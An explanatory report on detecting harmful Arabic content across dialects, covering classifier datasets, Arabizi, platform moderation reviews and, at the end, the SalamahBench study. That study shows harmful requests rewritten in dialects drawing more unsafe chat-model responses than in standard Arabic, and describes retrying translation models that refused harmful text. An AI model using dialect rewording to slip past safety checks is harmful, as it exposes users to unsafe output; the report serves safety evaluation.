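A simple classifier that weighs words and short strings of letters, with no prior knowledge of Arabic, reached a Macro-F1 of 0.93 on this dataset, only 0.02 below MARBERTv2, so a request's wording is clearly a strong predictor of its label. Harmful requests may naturally contain distinctive words, or the writers may have had favourite phrases. A classifier could benefit from either, because the random split put requests by the same writers into both the training and the test data. Four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, given only 14 examples in their instructions, scored between 0.70 and 0.74.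 They had far less chance to learn the writers' habits, which may be one reason for the large gap.

The gap between Egyptian (0.92) and Moroccan (0.69) is even wider for naming the kind of harm, but the scoring method may account for part of it. None of the Moroccan requests belong to adult content, one of the seven categories. Scoring software commonly gives a category a score of zero if the classifier predicts it but no text belongs to it. If that happened here, the Moroccan score over the other six categories would be about 0.80, the same as the Algerian score. Accuracy is also the same for Moroccan and Algerian, at 81%.

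Adult content, which makes up 55% of the Egyptian requests, is also the easiest category to recognise. The classifier identified 98.6% of it. If the classifier had recognised each category equally well in every variety, its accuracy would have been about 94% on Egyptian, 90% on Algerian and 87% on Moroccan, compared with actual figures of 95%, 81% and 81%. These estimates are rough because Zaghouani and colleagues report recognition rates for only three of the seven categories. They suggest that the mix of categories accounts for about half of the gap between Egyptian and Moroccan.

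The remaining gap is the best evidence in this dataset that classification is really weaker for Maghrebi dialects. Algerian and Moroccan scored 9 and 6 points below what their mix of categories would predict, while no other variety fell short by more than 3. The shortfall could come from a lack of Maghrebi text in pretraining or from a difference in how the Algerian and Moroccan teams used overlapping categories, such as bullying and harassment. The Egyptian team also worked separately, but so much of its data was adult content that categories were less likely to be confused.

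Three further tests on the existing data would help. The first is to score MSA, Syrian and Moroccan only on the three topics in which all of them have harmless requests, with equal numbers of training examples. The second is to leave Moroccan out of the pooled training data and then test the classifier on it. The third is to have Moroccan speakers from outside the project relabel the Moroccan errors, which could show how many came from the classifier rather than from wrong labels.

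### What pretraining on dialect changes

Before training on safety labels, models such as AraBERT and MARBERTv2 learn from raw text by predicting hidden words. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar internal representations. If the raw text includes plenty of Egyptian and Moroccan, an Egyptian insult and its Moroccan counterpart may have similar representations, so a label on one also helps the model classify the other. A classifier that only counts words can't make this connection. A model trained only on MSA may split an unfamiliar dialect word into fragments that carry little meaning. Husain and Uzuner suspected in 2021 that AraBERT had this problem.

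Pretraining helps with unseen datasets even when the pretraining text is mostly MSA. In the Beirut thesis, AraBERT had AUCs of 0.91, 0.93 and 0.85, compared with 0.84, 0.89 and 0.78 for a combination of three simpler classifiers. Pretraining on dialectal text sometimes improves results further. In Husain's dissertation, a dialectal model beat a non-dialectal one on some offensive language datasets. In *DialectSentEval 2026*, models pretrained on a lot of dialectal social media consistently beat both general MSA models and large language models given only instructions. On the sexism comments in MuDAS, however, the mostly MSA model AraBERT did slightly better than MARBERT.

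The amount of text seems to matter a good deal. In *From FusHa to Folk*, Khalak, Issam and Spanakis (2026) compared models pretrained on MSA, on a mixture of dialects and on single dialects. They left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its internal representations, so that the results would reflect what the model had learned from raw text. The tasks were recognising sentiment, names and parts of speech.

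Models pretrained on MSA often did well on dialects, but better on some than on others. Part of the difference followed geography, which Khalak and colleagues measured as each country's distance from Yemen, their stand-in for MSA because some studies find Yemeni Arabic closest to the classical language. A model built for one dialect was consistently better only when it was trained on a large amount of text in that dialect. A Saudi model was trained on 2.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), an Egyptian one on 1.07 billion, a Moroccan one on 100 million and an Algerian one on 20 million, compared with 12.6 billion for the main MSA model.

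Haj Ahmed and colleagues found the same limit on a much smaller scale. They trained word representations on about 22,000 words of Levantine and used them to classify L-HSAB with two types of classifier. The F1 scores were 0.44 and 0.35, lower than with word counts (about 0.72 for both) or with representations trained on a large general Arabic collection (0.68 and 0.70).

Adding more dialects to one model doesn't always improve it either. Khalak and colleagues found signs of interference in models meant to cover all the dialects, where learning one variety seems to make the model worse at another. Bokaei and colleagues saw something similar when combining labelled data from different languages. Training on all 14 languages lowered the score on Arabic from 91 to 87, while training on a group of languages that transferred well to one another raised it to 93.

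These results make Zaghouani and colleagues' explanation for the Moroccan gap plausible, since raw Moroccan text is scarcer than Egyptian or Saudi text. A developer could test it by continuing MARBERTv2's pretraining on unlabelled Moroccan text, then training it on the same safety labels. A rise in the Moroccan score to the Syrian level would mean the model had lacked Moroccan text, but if the score barely moved, the developer could check the labels next.

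## Code-switching, Latin-script Arabic and changes of register

Many Moroccans also use Latin letters or switch into French online, so a developer who gathered only Arabic-script text to improve a model's Moroccan Arabic would miss part of what they write. Zaghouani and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset may not capture code-switched content. Real Moroccan comments may therefore be even harder to classify than the weak Moroccan scores indicate.

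### One harmless sentence in four forms

A woman in Algeria can write "I am happy" in Arabic script, in Latin letters, or with French words mixed in. In *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, Assoudi (2025) cleaned Moroccan comments by removing every sentence in which more than half of the characters were Latin, then deleting the Latin characters from the rest. The last column of the table shows what would remain of each version of "I am happy" after the same cleaning.

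| Form | Sentence | Latin share of letters | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | راني فرحانة | 0% | the whole sentence |
| Arabizi | rani fer7ana | 100% | nothing |
| Mostly Arabic mix | راني très فرحانة | 29% | راني فرحانة |
| Mostly French mix | راني très contente | 75% | nothing |

The third sentence loses only the French word for "very", but the same step would delete the only insult in an Arabic comment if that insult were in French. If annotators had labelled the full comment, the harmless remainder would keep its toxic label. Assoudi wanted to exclude comments dominated by French or English because his company's classifier wasn't built for them. That is a fair reason, but the classifier's reported 83% accuracy applies only to Arabic-script text.

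In Arabizi, the digit 7 stands for a strong h because it looks like the Arabic letter ح. Other digits stand for different sounds in different countries. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* reports a survey that asked 189 Arabic speakers to spell everyday words in Latin letters. The digit 8 stood for gh in Egyptian, Lebanese and Tunisian spellings, but for h in Algerian and Moroccan ones. Lebanese participants mostly wrote *raqiq* ("thin") as r2i2, and Moroccans as r9i9.

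Spelling also varies within a country. Participants produced an average of 3.8 different spellings per word in Lebanon and 6.6 in Algeria. The study also cites an earlier count of 69 spellings of "God willing" in a collection of Algerian comments. A classifier that counts whole words treats *fer7ana*, *far7ana* and *ferhana* as three unrelated words, so it needs examples of each. A classifier that uses short strings of letters can detect the strings these spellings share.

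One Latin-script spelling can also stand for two Arabic words. *Qalb* means "heart" and *kalb* means "dog", a common insult. Some writers use k for both initial consonants, which are different letters in Arabic script, so *ya kalbi* could mean "my darling" or "my dog".

An annotator may also need to know two languages. An Egyptian who reads no French will understand at most "I am" in *rani très contente* ("I am very happy"). If she mislabels comments like this one, a researcher who records only the annotators' dialects may attribute her errors to Algerian Arabic rather than to French. French may be especially common in Arabizi. In *Tunisian Arabizi*, Gugliotta (2024) studied how the Latin alphabet makes it easier to bring French vocabulary into Tunisian. In the spelling survey, 11 participants said they can switch languages without changing keyboards.

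### Who writes Arabizi, and who can place it

Arabizi spread when phones didn't properly support Arabic script, and its use may be falling. In all five countries with enough survey responses, more people said they were using it less than said they were using it more. Ten Egyptians had stopped using it, compared with at most one person in each of the other countries. The survey recruited mainly through social media and research mailing lists, so its results don't measure how common Arabizi is in any country. But dropping Latin-script comments probably loses less of the conversation in Egypt than in Morocco or Algeria.

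One advantage of the varied spelling is that it gives clues to where a writer comes from. The researchers chose sentences without country-specific vocabulary and had people from the five countries write them in Arabizi. Egyptian, Lebanese and Moroccan annotators recognised at least 90% of the versions written by people from their own country. The researchers conclude that people fluent in Arabizi can often guess a dialect better from Arabizi than from Arabic script. Arabizi comments may therefore be easier to send to a native speaker of the right dialect than the same comments in Arabic script.

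This works less well between neighbouring dialects. Algerian annotators mistook at least 80% of the Moroccan versions for Algerian. The researchers removed sentences with swearing, so the study can't show whether people judge abuse equally well in both scripts.

A single variety tag hides much of the mixing. *Digital diglossia* (2026) sorted 10,000 posts from X and Facebook into standard or colloquial Arabic, and assigned mixed posts according to their dominant features. This is workable for measuring how much dialect people use, but it could mislead for safety labels, because the only insult in a post that is nine-tenths MSA may be in the Egyptian part. ALDi scores do reflect a mixture of MSA and dialect, but the scale has no place for French because it measures distance from MSA.

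### Algerian and Tunisian abuse datasets

Few datasets of abusive language include mixed text, and most of those are North African. *Sexism detection* (2021) describes an early one, made up of about 3,800 Algerian YouTube comments that switch between Arabic, French and English, of which 792 are hateful. Boucherit and Abainia (2022), in *Offensive Language Detection in Under-resourced Algerian Dialectal Arabic Language*, judged it too small to cover the many ways of writing the same thing.

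Boucherit and Abainia's own dataset started with 10,258 Facebook comments in Arabic script, Arabizi or both. Two of five Algerian annotators labelled each comment as normal, offensive or abusive, and a third person settled disagreements. The published counts imply that the first two agreed on 79% of the 8,749 comments that received a final label. Boucherit and Abainia report no kappa. They also dropped comments that were unclear or difficult to label, which raises agreement and may have removed some of the comments where mixing made labelling hardest.

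Under another of their rules, they dropped harmless comments written entirely in French, English or Berber but kept offensive ones. A classifier trained on the result could wrongly learn that French itself is a sign of abuse. Comments written only in Latin letters are offensive more often than the rest of the corpus, though the rule may not be the only reason.

The best simple classifier separated harmless from harmful comments with 75% accuracy. Two neural networks trained from scratch reached only 52%, which is what a classifier would get by calling every comment harmful. Boucherit and Abainia attribute this to the small training set and the lack of standard spelling. Their annotators tagged each comment as MSA, dialect or a mixture of the two, but had no tag for a mixture of Arabic and French. The paper doesn't break down the results by tag or by script.

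*TEET! Tunisian Dataset for Toxic Speech Detection* (Gharbi, Arfaoui and colleagues, 2021) describes 10,091 comments that the researchers collected by searching social media for abusive keywords. They labelled 6,118 as abusive, 3,155 as hateful and only 818 as normal. Two Tunisians each labelled half, so there is no measure of their agreement. The best word-based classifier had an F1 of 0.89 on the three labels. When the researchers added 6,039 comments from an older Tunisian dataset, the best score fell to 0.85, perhaps because the two teams had used different guidelines.

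They also compared three pretrained language models on the combined data. XLM-R, a multilingual model, scored 0.85 at telling normal comments from toxic ones. The dialectal model MARBERT scored 0.78, and the mainly MSA model ARBERT scored 0.74. Tunisian borrows from French and Italian, so a multilingual model may well have an advantage. But the researchers kept most of each model fixed during training, and word-based classifiers reached 0.93, so the comparison is weak evidence about what the pretrained models could do. It also doesn't separate comments with French from those without.

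Lanasri, Olano and colleagues (2023) built an Algerian hate speech corpus from a list of keywords. According to HackerNoon's *Hate Speech Detection in Algerian Dialect Using Deep Learning*, which republishes their method, a program marked a text as hateful if it contained any of 1,298 words. It tagged 200,000 texts, all in Arabic characters, and annotators validated 5,644 of them. Keywords in Arabic script can't match insults written in Arabizi. To detect Arabizi insults, this method needs a second list with many spellings of each word, or a program that first converts Arabizi to Arabic script.

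Newer datasets cover more kinds of text. *MAGHREB-HOF* contains Maghrebi comments in dialect, Arabizi and mixtures with French or English, labelled as clean, hate, insult or profanity. Its files are under embargo until a companion article appears. The main experiments use a "high-confidence" subset, so their scores are probably higher than a moderation system would achieve on all comments. *ALG-Misogyny* (Toumi, Bouafia and Naam, 2025) contains Algerian comments collected for detecting misogyny. In Tunisia, Bechir, Mekki and colleagues assembled 10,802 images in five categories, including hate and violence, because much cyberbullying combines pictures with text.

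None of these projects has reported separate scores for mixed and unmixed comments. The nearest evidence comes from a Tunisian sentiment dataset. In *TunDC*, Boulahia and Mars (2026) trained a model on several writing systems and reached a Macro-F1 of 0.83. Accuracy rose by about 8% when they split the data so that each part had a similar balance of scripts as well as sentiments. The gain is surprisingly large, because a random split of 20,044 comments should already come close to that balance, but it still suggests that scores depend on script.

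Work on Arabizi alone shows that classifiers can detect abuse without converting it to Arabic script, but a good score on Arabizi from one country does not guarantee a good score on Arabizi from another. Classifiers trained on Algerian and Lebanese Arabizi have done well on more text from the same sources, but missed most hateful sentences in Egyptian Arabizi. The Egyptian sentences were artificial, so dialect may not explain the whole failure.

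### Formality and dialect

Diglossia makes register easy to confuse with dialect, but Keleg and colleagues point out that people can also speak MSA informally or dialect formally. In a formal speech, a speaker might use MSA to sound authoritative and dialect to win sympathy. The same hostile message could therefore appear in at least four settings:

| | Formal | Everyday |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | a party's written statement | a mock-solemn joke between friends |
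| Dialect | a politician's speech to supporters | a reply in an online quarrel |

If annotators are more lenient towards MSA than towards dialect, or the reverse, the cause could be the words, the level of formality or the occasion.

Formal wording could make a post either more or less likely to be labelled harmful. A call to expel refugees may seem like a political opinion in careful MSA and like abuse in dialect. But the formal wording may also make the threat seem more deliberate, while the dialect version may seem like venting.

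### Religious formulas and quoted insults

Someone who otherwise writes in dialect may quote a prayer or other religious formula in formal Arabic, which lowers the comment's ALDi score. Because these words are familiar, disagreement about them is more likely to come from norms or context than from dialect.

The word "God" alone does not reliably indicate harm. It occurs 910 times in the Tunisian comments that Gharbi and colleagues collected, both in religious discussion and in swearing. *Exploratory Arabic Offensive Language Dataset Analysis* (2021) lists it among the top words of both the hateful and the harmless class in another dataset.

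Who the formula is aimed at matters more. A person might say "God suffices me, and He is the best disposer of affairs" after suffering an injustice. Adding "concerning you" turns it into an accusation, and Boucherit and Abainia's corpus labels an Arabizi version offensive. Someone who reads it as an appeal to divine justice could reasonably disagree with that label. In a much clearer case, quoted by Assoudi, a Moroccan commenter insults a man and asks God to curse whoever raised him. OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation tools both passed the comment as harmless. Models can also err in the other direction. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged religious advice that Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators had accepted.

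People who quote or report hostile text may not share its hostility, but labelling rules often make no allowance for this. Boucherit and Abainia define a comment as abusive if it contains swear words or sexual content. Under the rule that HackerNoon reproduces, a message is hateful if it contains any hateful word. A journalist's word-for-word report of a racist chant would therefore be labelled abusive or hateful under these rules. *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* is less rigid and considers what the writer meant.

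A reader can often spot a quotation by its punctuation or by a sudden change from MSA to dialect. Boucherit and Abainia removed punctuation, including quotation marks, before training their simple classifiers, and Assoudi removed it from his test comments. A classifier that only counts words can't use the change of variety either, because it ignores word order. None of these datasets has a separate label for quotation or news reporting, so researchers can't easily measure how many false positives such texts cause.

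### The missing rewrites

To find out whether register changes a label, researchers would have to rewrite the same hostile text in formal and everyday Arabic and have people label each version. No published study appears to have done this by late 2026.

*TDMulti* (Torjmen and Haddar, 2026) comes closest to testing whether labels transfer. It pairs 3,100 Tunisian comments with manually matched MSA equivalents and labels them for hate speech, sentiment, sarcasm and topic. There are 12,400 labels, or one per task for each pair, so the MSA version apparently shares the label of the original. Zaghouani and colleagues tried to keep the same intent across MSA and dialects where possible, but their dataset has no field that links the different versions of a request. *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite 10,500 harmful posts in MSA and three dialects, producing 84,000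 rewrites. Those rewrites were meant to remove the harm, so they can't show how people judge harmful content in different varieties.

Torjmen and Haddar's pairs could still provide a first test. Each Tunisian annotator would label only the MSA or the dialect version of a comment, because anyone who saw both might repeat their first answer. Since the annotators would know the dialect, misreading it would be unlikely to explain a difference in labels. Formality could still explain one, because the MSA versions are probably more formal. Adding a formal Tunisian version and an informal MSA version of each comment would separate the effect of formality from that of dialect.

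## Reports on deployed moderation

Social media companies moderate Arabic in every mixture of dialect, script and register, but publish almost nothing about how often they make mistakes. Most of what outsiders know comes from a review Meta commissioned of its own conduct in 2021 and a set of interviews in 2024. Both suggest that moderators often judge posts in dialects they don't fully understand. Neither gives an error rate for any dialect, and both describe rules and working conditions that also cause mistakes.

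### Meta's conduct in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas, and civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, recommended an independent study of moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which in September 2022 published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*.

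BSR interviewed Meta staff and people affected by the moderation, analysed data on Arabic and Hebrew cases, and examined individual removals. It concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. It gave no figures because it judged the data not good enough to publish.

More mistakes per Arabic-speaking user doesn't prove that decisions about Arabic posts were less accurate. Suppose Meta checked 100 posts for every 1,000 Arabic-speaking users and 20 for every 1,000 Hebrew-speaking users, and wrongly removed 10% of the posts it checked in each language. Arabic speakers would lose ten harmless posts per 1,000 users and Hebrew speakers two. BSR found that Meta proactively detected potential violations at a much higher rate in Arabic, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Data were also lacking on how much content in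 each language broke the rules.

BSR suggested two dialect-related causes. Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect, and its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects. The classifiers had learned from the decisions of reviewers, who probably made some mistakes because they didn't know the language or culture well. Hebrew reviewers rarely had this problem, since Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in one country. BSR measured neither effect, and asked Meta to investigate both.

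In the same month, reviewers also faced up to ten times the usual number of cases on peak days, and a worker in Meta's outsourced services added #AlAqsa to a block list after finding the Al Aqsa Brigade on a US Treasury list. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem.

Meta also banned praise of organisations it had designated as dangerous. The ban covered Hamas even when users praised something it had done as the government of Gaza. Palestinians were therefore more likely than Israelis to break the rule, and the penalties were severe. A reviewer from Gaza would have had to apply the same rule, so matching reviewers to dialects more closely would not have prevented removals under it.

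### Sending posts to reviewers by dialect

Two of BSR's 21 recommendations were to improve the routing of Arabic posts by dialect and to consider a dialect-specific classifier. Meta (2022) was exploring the first and had begun experiments on the second, but the classifier it described would only identify a post's dialect to help choose a reviewer, not judge whether the post was harmful. Meta (2023) marked the classifier recommendation as complete and planned to add dialect identification to its existing systems. The company seems to have decided against separate harm classifiers for each dialect, but it didn't publish its analysis.

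Routing by dialect took longer. In the 2023 update, Meta reported that a review of two years of internal data had favoured it for the most severe kinds of content. Meta (2024) still listed the work as in progress, but said it had routed Arabic content "more appropriately" after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In October 2024, civil society organisations complained to Meta in a joint letter that its response to the review was insufficient (ARTICLE 19, *Israel and Palestine*, 2024).

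Meta (2025) reports that in November 2024 it launched a system that detects a post's dialect and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. Meta counts the recommendation as complete and expects the system to reduce errors. It gives no error rates from before or after the launch, and it does not explain what happens when too few suitable moderators are available, as happened in May 2021. Some posts will still go to the wrong moderators because automatic dialect identification is unreliable.

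Meta's decision to build the system is some evidence that mismatched reviewers were making mistakes. Meta would have had little reason to make what it called a "fundamental change" to its systems if two years of its own data had shown no benefit. But it was also under public pressure to accept the recommendation, and without the data, nobody outside the company can tell how large the expected benefit was.

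### Moderators in the Maghreb

*Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, examines how social media platforms moderate content in Moroccan, Algerian and Tunisian Arabic. The 14 interviewees were six current or former moderators at outsourcing firms in the Maghreb, six people who had worked at Meta, TikTok, YouTube or Twitter (now X), and two digital rights advocates. Elswah also held five focus groups with users, surveyed another 111 users and organised a discussion among language technology researchers.

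Participants named six outsourcing firms, in four Arab countries, that moderate Arabic content for several technology companies. These firms assign moderators content from any Arab country, regardless of the moderator's nationality. An Egyptian may therefore have to judge a Tunisian video, as Elswah explains in *Content Moderation in the Global South* (2025), a summary for the foundation that funded the research. Bergman and Diab's Facebook data came from a similar arrangement, in which annotators living in Morocco labelled posts from ten countries.

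Applicants for these moderation jobs needed moderate English and had to pass interviews with a recruiter and a psychologist. They then trained for up to a month and took tests on the company's policies and on Arabic dialects. The dialect test can't have been very demanding everywhere, because one moderator said that knowledge of dialects had not been a criterion at the beginning. The same moderator blamed most mistakes on a poor understanding of the language. Even people from neighbouring countries can misunderstand each other. For example, *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.

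The six moderators can reliably describe how their employers assigned work, but one person's claim about "most" mistakes is only an impression. Time pressure is another likely cause of mistakes. A TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day, sometimes at higher speed, and had between 20 seconds and a minute to decide on each. People working at that pace will miss irony even in their own dialect.

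The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Content Moderation in the Global South* later compared Arabic with Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It found that moderators in these languages generally have to review dialects other than their own, which leads to many errors. One exception was JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform that assigns moderators content in their native language. Its users were largely satisfied, but that doesn't show how accurate the decisions were.

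### Different rules for different regions

TikTok divided Arab countries into three regions, each with its own list of slurs and cultural rules. The first region was Egypt and the Levant, the second was Sudan, Yemen and the Gulf, and the third was the Maghreb. According to Elswah, a woman in short sleeves was unacceptable in the second region but acceptable in the other two. The same video could therefore correctly receive opposite labels in Saudi Arabia and Tunisia.

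Meta, YouTube and X mostly apply the same policies worldwide, although Meta keeps a list of slurs for each country. TikTok's rules vary by region, so a difference between its Saudi and Tunisian labels is harder to interpret. It may come from the instructions rather than the moderators' understanding or personal values. TikTok's moderators found the regional rules confusing, and experienced ones wrote their own guide for new colleagues. By the time of the interviews, TikTok had merged the first two regions. If the merged region has a single rule on short sleeves, some older labels must now be wrong.

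### Training data for Maghrebi Arabic

A language specialist at a social media company told Elswah that many models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic perform worse than those trained on MSA because there is too little data in those dialects. The datasets are particularly short of Arabizi and code-switching. Several researchers from the region blamed inconsistent and inaccurate labels on a lack of funding and on annotators who don't speak Maghrebi dialects. Elswah reports that technology companies buy labelled data from outside firms, which often let Arabic speakers from any country annotate any dialect.

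These accounts fit classifiers' low scores on Moroccan Arabic in published tests. They don't show whether companies should first collect more text or correct their existing labels, since either too little text or incorrect labels could make a classifier perform badly. The specialists gave no scores for deployed classifiers.

One of the study's examples has little to do with dialect. Content creators noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing *Allahu akbar* ("God is the greatest"), a phrase that Arabic speakers use in prayer and to express joy, but that also appears in terrorist contexts. A researcher suggested that nobody involved in training the company's models knew how the phrase is ordinarily used. Arabs everywhere know the phrase, so more Moroccan vocabulary in the training data would not have helped. The company needed to include harmless uses of the phrase in that data,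 or to have someone on the team who would notice that they were missing.

About 41% of the survey's participants had had content removed or restricted. When asked why, 25 people chose political reasons and only seven thought the company didn't understand their language. They could not see who had reviewed their posts, so their answers are better evidence of distrust than of what caused the removals.

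### The word "shaheed"

The errors described in the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) have almost nothing to do with dialect. *Shaheed*, usually translated as "martyr", can praise someone who died while committing an attack, but people also use it for soldiers, for victims of violence or natural disasters, and, in some Muslim communities, as a personal name.

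Meta treated *shaheed* as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals. The usual exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation didn't apply, so even news reports had to be removed. Meta told the Oversight Board that *shaheed* probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It also acknowledged that it was removing speech not intended as praise, particularly from Arabic speakers.

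Misreading can't explain those removals. A moderator could speak the writer's dialect, recognise the post as neutral news and still have to delete it. An internal audit that compared the decision with the policy would count the deletion as correct, although it misrepresents what the writer meant. Meta chose the blanket rule because intention is hard to judge consistently across so many posts. It began to reconsider the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement.

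The Board recommended that Meta remove such posts only if they showed a weapon, stated an intention to carry or use one, referred to an event on Meta's list of attacks, or broke another rule. The exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation would apply in every case. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed"* (2024) reports that the company tested this approach on a sample of real posts and found that it caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting too much speech. Meta agreed in July 2024 to adopt the change in full. A news report that Meta had correctly labelled as a violation under the old rule could be acceptable under the new one.

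### From moderation decision to training label

In the same document, Meta says that reviewers mark which policy a post violates and that it uses their decisions to train and refine its classifiers. It also deliberately sends reviewers content that the classifiers handle badly. This is a sensible way to improve a classifier if the reviewers understand the content. If they don't, Meta collects extra labels for the content that both the classifiers and the reviewers handle worst.

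In a hypothetical example, a Palestinian idiom appears in 100 harmless posts, and reviewers from elsewhere mistake it for a threat in 60. A classifier trained on these decisions estimates a 60% chance that a post with the idiom is a violation. If it flags everything above 50%, it will flag all 100 posts. If the reviewers had misread only 20 posts, the classifier would have estimated 20% and flagged none. Training can therefore remove occasional mistakes but extend a common misreading to every post that contains the idiom.

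A platform will usually require more than 60% confidence before it deletes a post automatically, so a person may see the post first. But if that person comes from the same pool of reviewers, they have a 60% chance of misreading it too, and their misreading becomes a new training label. Meta also reassesses many of its classifiers after each human review, so a classifier appears correct when the reviewer makes the same mistake.

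BSR found that Meta reversed wrong decisions when users appealed, but the penalties remained for users who did not appeal. Routing by dialect should make newer labels more accurate, but labels from before November 2024 may still contain the old mistakes. Meta does not mention relabelling them in its 2025 update.

This reuse of decisions is best documented at Meta, since both the company and BSR describe it. Elswah's study also covers TikTok, YouTube and X, but doesn't establish whether they train classifiers on their moderators' decisions. The study reports that technology companies in general buy labels from annotation firms, which can introduce similar misreadings. However, the classifier's output doesn't necessarily determine which posts a firm labels next, so the errors may not compound in the same way.

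### Accuracy figures that companies don't publish

Meta has some of the figures that would settle these questions. It audits both human and automated decisions, and in 2022 it told BSR that it had "a robust accuracy program" covering Arabic. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish performance figures for the classifiers that enforce its policy on dangerous organisations, in a form that allowed comparison between languages or regions. Meta refused, citing "a number of limitations" that it didn't explain.

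Disclosures since then are of limited use. In an appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta describes a transparency report for Türkiye that covers the number, qualifications and linguistic expertise of moderation staff. Meta's updates on the BSR review contain nothing comparable for Arabic dialects. TikTok removed 11,772,196 videos in Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and Lebanon between October and December 2025, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026). Nobody can calculate an error rate from this total without knowing how many removals were mistaken or how many harmful videos stayed up.

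Even an error rate for each dialect would be hard to interpret. If Meta made more mistakes on Palestinian than on Egyptian posts, unfamiliar vocabulary could be the cause, but Palestinians also write more about groups on Meta's list of dangerous organisations, and do so during wars when reviewers are overwhelmed.

A company could separate some of these causes by having a Palestinian moderator and one from another country review the same random sample of Palestinian posts, with the same rules and time limit. Palestinian specialists would then judge each post without seeing either decision. Policy and workload could not explain a difference between the two moderators' decisions. Asking both moderators what each post meant would help to separate misreadings from differences in norms.

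### Language models as moderators

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation and said they could work in 98% of the languages people speak online. If Arabic counts as one language, that figure doesn't show whether the models work in Moroccan or Yemeni Arabic. The Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) responded in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the possible benefits for languages with little training data, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They also urged Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

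A language model that works from written policies may need fewer labels from moderators, which would weaken the cycle of copied mistakes. But it can still apply norms that local people reject, as GPT-5.6 Terra did with religious advice in MuDAS.

The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened a public consultation on 1 October. The Board asked how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, how well they moderate languages with little data, when they should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could test and audit them. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will draw on this in a report for the whole industry. The consultation doesn't mention dialects specifically, so accuracy on "Arabic" could be reported as a single number, and good results on Egyptian or MSA might hide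 poor ones on Moroccan.

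## The same harmful request in standard Arabic and in dialects

Developers also often report a chat model's safety in Arabic as a single score. The best evidence on whether such a score holds across dialects comes from SalamahBench. Abdelnasser and colleagues sent four models the same harmful requests in MSA and in Saudi, Egyptian, Syrian, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. Three of the models gave more unsafe responses in dialect on average, and the fourth showed no clear change. However, a few small categories account for much of the difference. The benchmark also contains no harmless requests, and other work suggests that some models refuse more of those in dialect as well.

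### One request in six varieties

Each of the 8,270 requests in SalamahBench exists in all six varieties, so the intent and the kind of harm should stay the same while the wording changes. If a model got different requests in MSA and Moroccan Arabic, its responses may differ because the requests ask for different things.

Abdelnasser and colleagues took nearly all the requests from nine existing datasets and put them into MSA. Two language models screened the requests, and people then confirmed that each one was harmful and checked its category. The requests fall into eleven named categories, such as privacy and hate, and a mixed group of 3,503 "others".

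Gemini 3.5 Flash translated the MSA requests into the dialects and revised its own drafts. Translation models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text, and dropping those requests would have made the benchmark milder. The researchers found 157 refusals and resolved all but two by retrying or using another model.

The study tested four models. Three were built for Arabic: ALLaM 2 (7 billion parameters), Fanar 2 (27 billion) and Karnak 1 (41 billion). The fourth, Qwen 3.8 (27 billion), is a general multilingual model. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, labelled every response as safe, controversial or unsafe.

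### Attack success rate and the two shifts

The attack success rate is the share of responses that the guard model judges unsafe. In the main results, "controversial" responses count as unsafe:

attack success rate = (unsafe + controversial responses) / all responses

To get an overall rate for a model in one variety, Abdelnasser and colleagues calculate the rate in each of the eleven named categories and take the plain average. They then use two measures of change:

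Dialect Shift = average rate in the dialect − average rate in MSA

Category-Specific Dialect Deviation = (category's rate in the dialect − category's rate in MSA) − Dialect Shift

For example, ALLaM's rate on intellectual property requests is 22.9% in MSA and 40.4% in Moroccan, a rise of 17.5 percentage points. Its Dialect Shift for Moroccan is +0.9, so the deviation is 17.5 − 0.9 = 16.6 points. ALLaM's results therefore worsened much more in Moroccan on intellectual property requests than on its average category.

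A category can improve and still have a positive deviation. ALLaM's rate on hate requests fell from 3.3% in MSA to 3.0% in Syrian, but the deviation is +0.6 because the other categories fell further on average.

These are the average rates for the three Arabic models, in per cent:

| | MSA | Saudi | Moroccan | Syrian | Lebanese | Egyptian | Mean shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 7.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 | −0.8 |
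| Fanar | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 12.9 | +1.5 |
| Karnak | 21.5 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 | +3.9 |

The mean shifts for Fanar and Karnak are statistically significant, but ALLaM's is not (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +0.1). Qwen 3.8 was the safest of the four models in MSA, with an unsafe response rate of 1.3%, but its rate rose to between 3.4% and 5.9% in the dialects. A developer who tested it only in MSA would have missed most of its unsafe responses.

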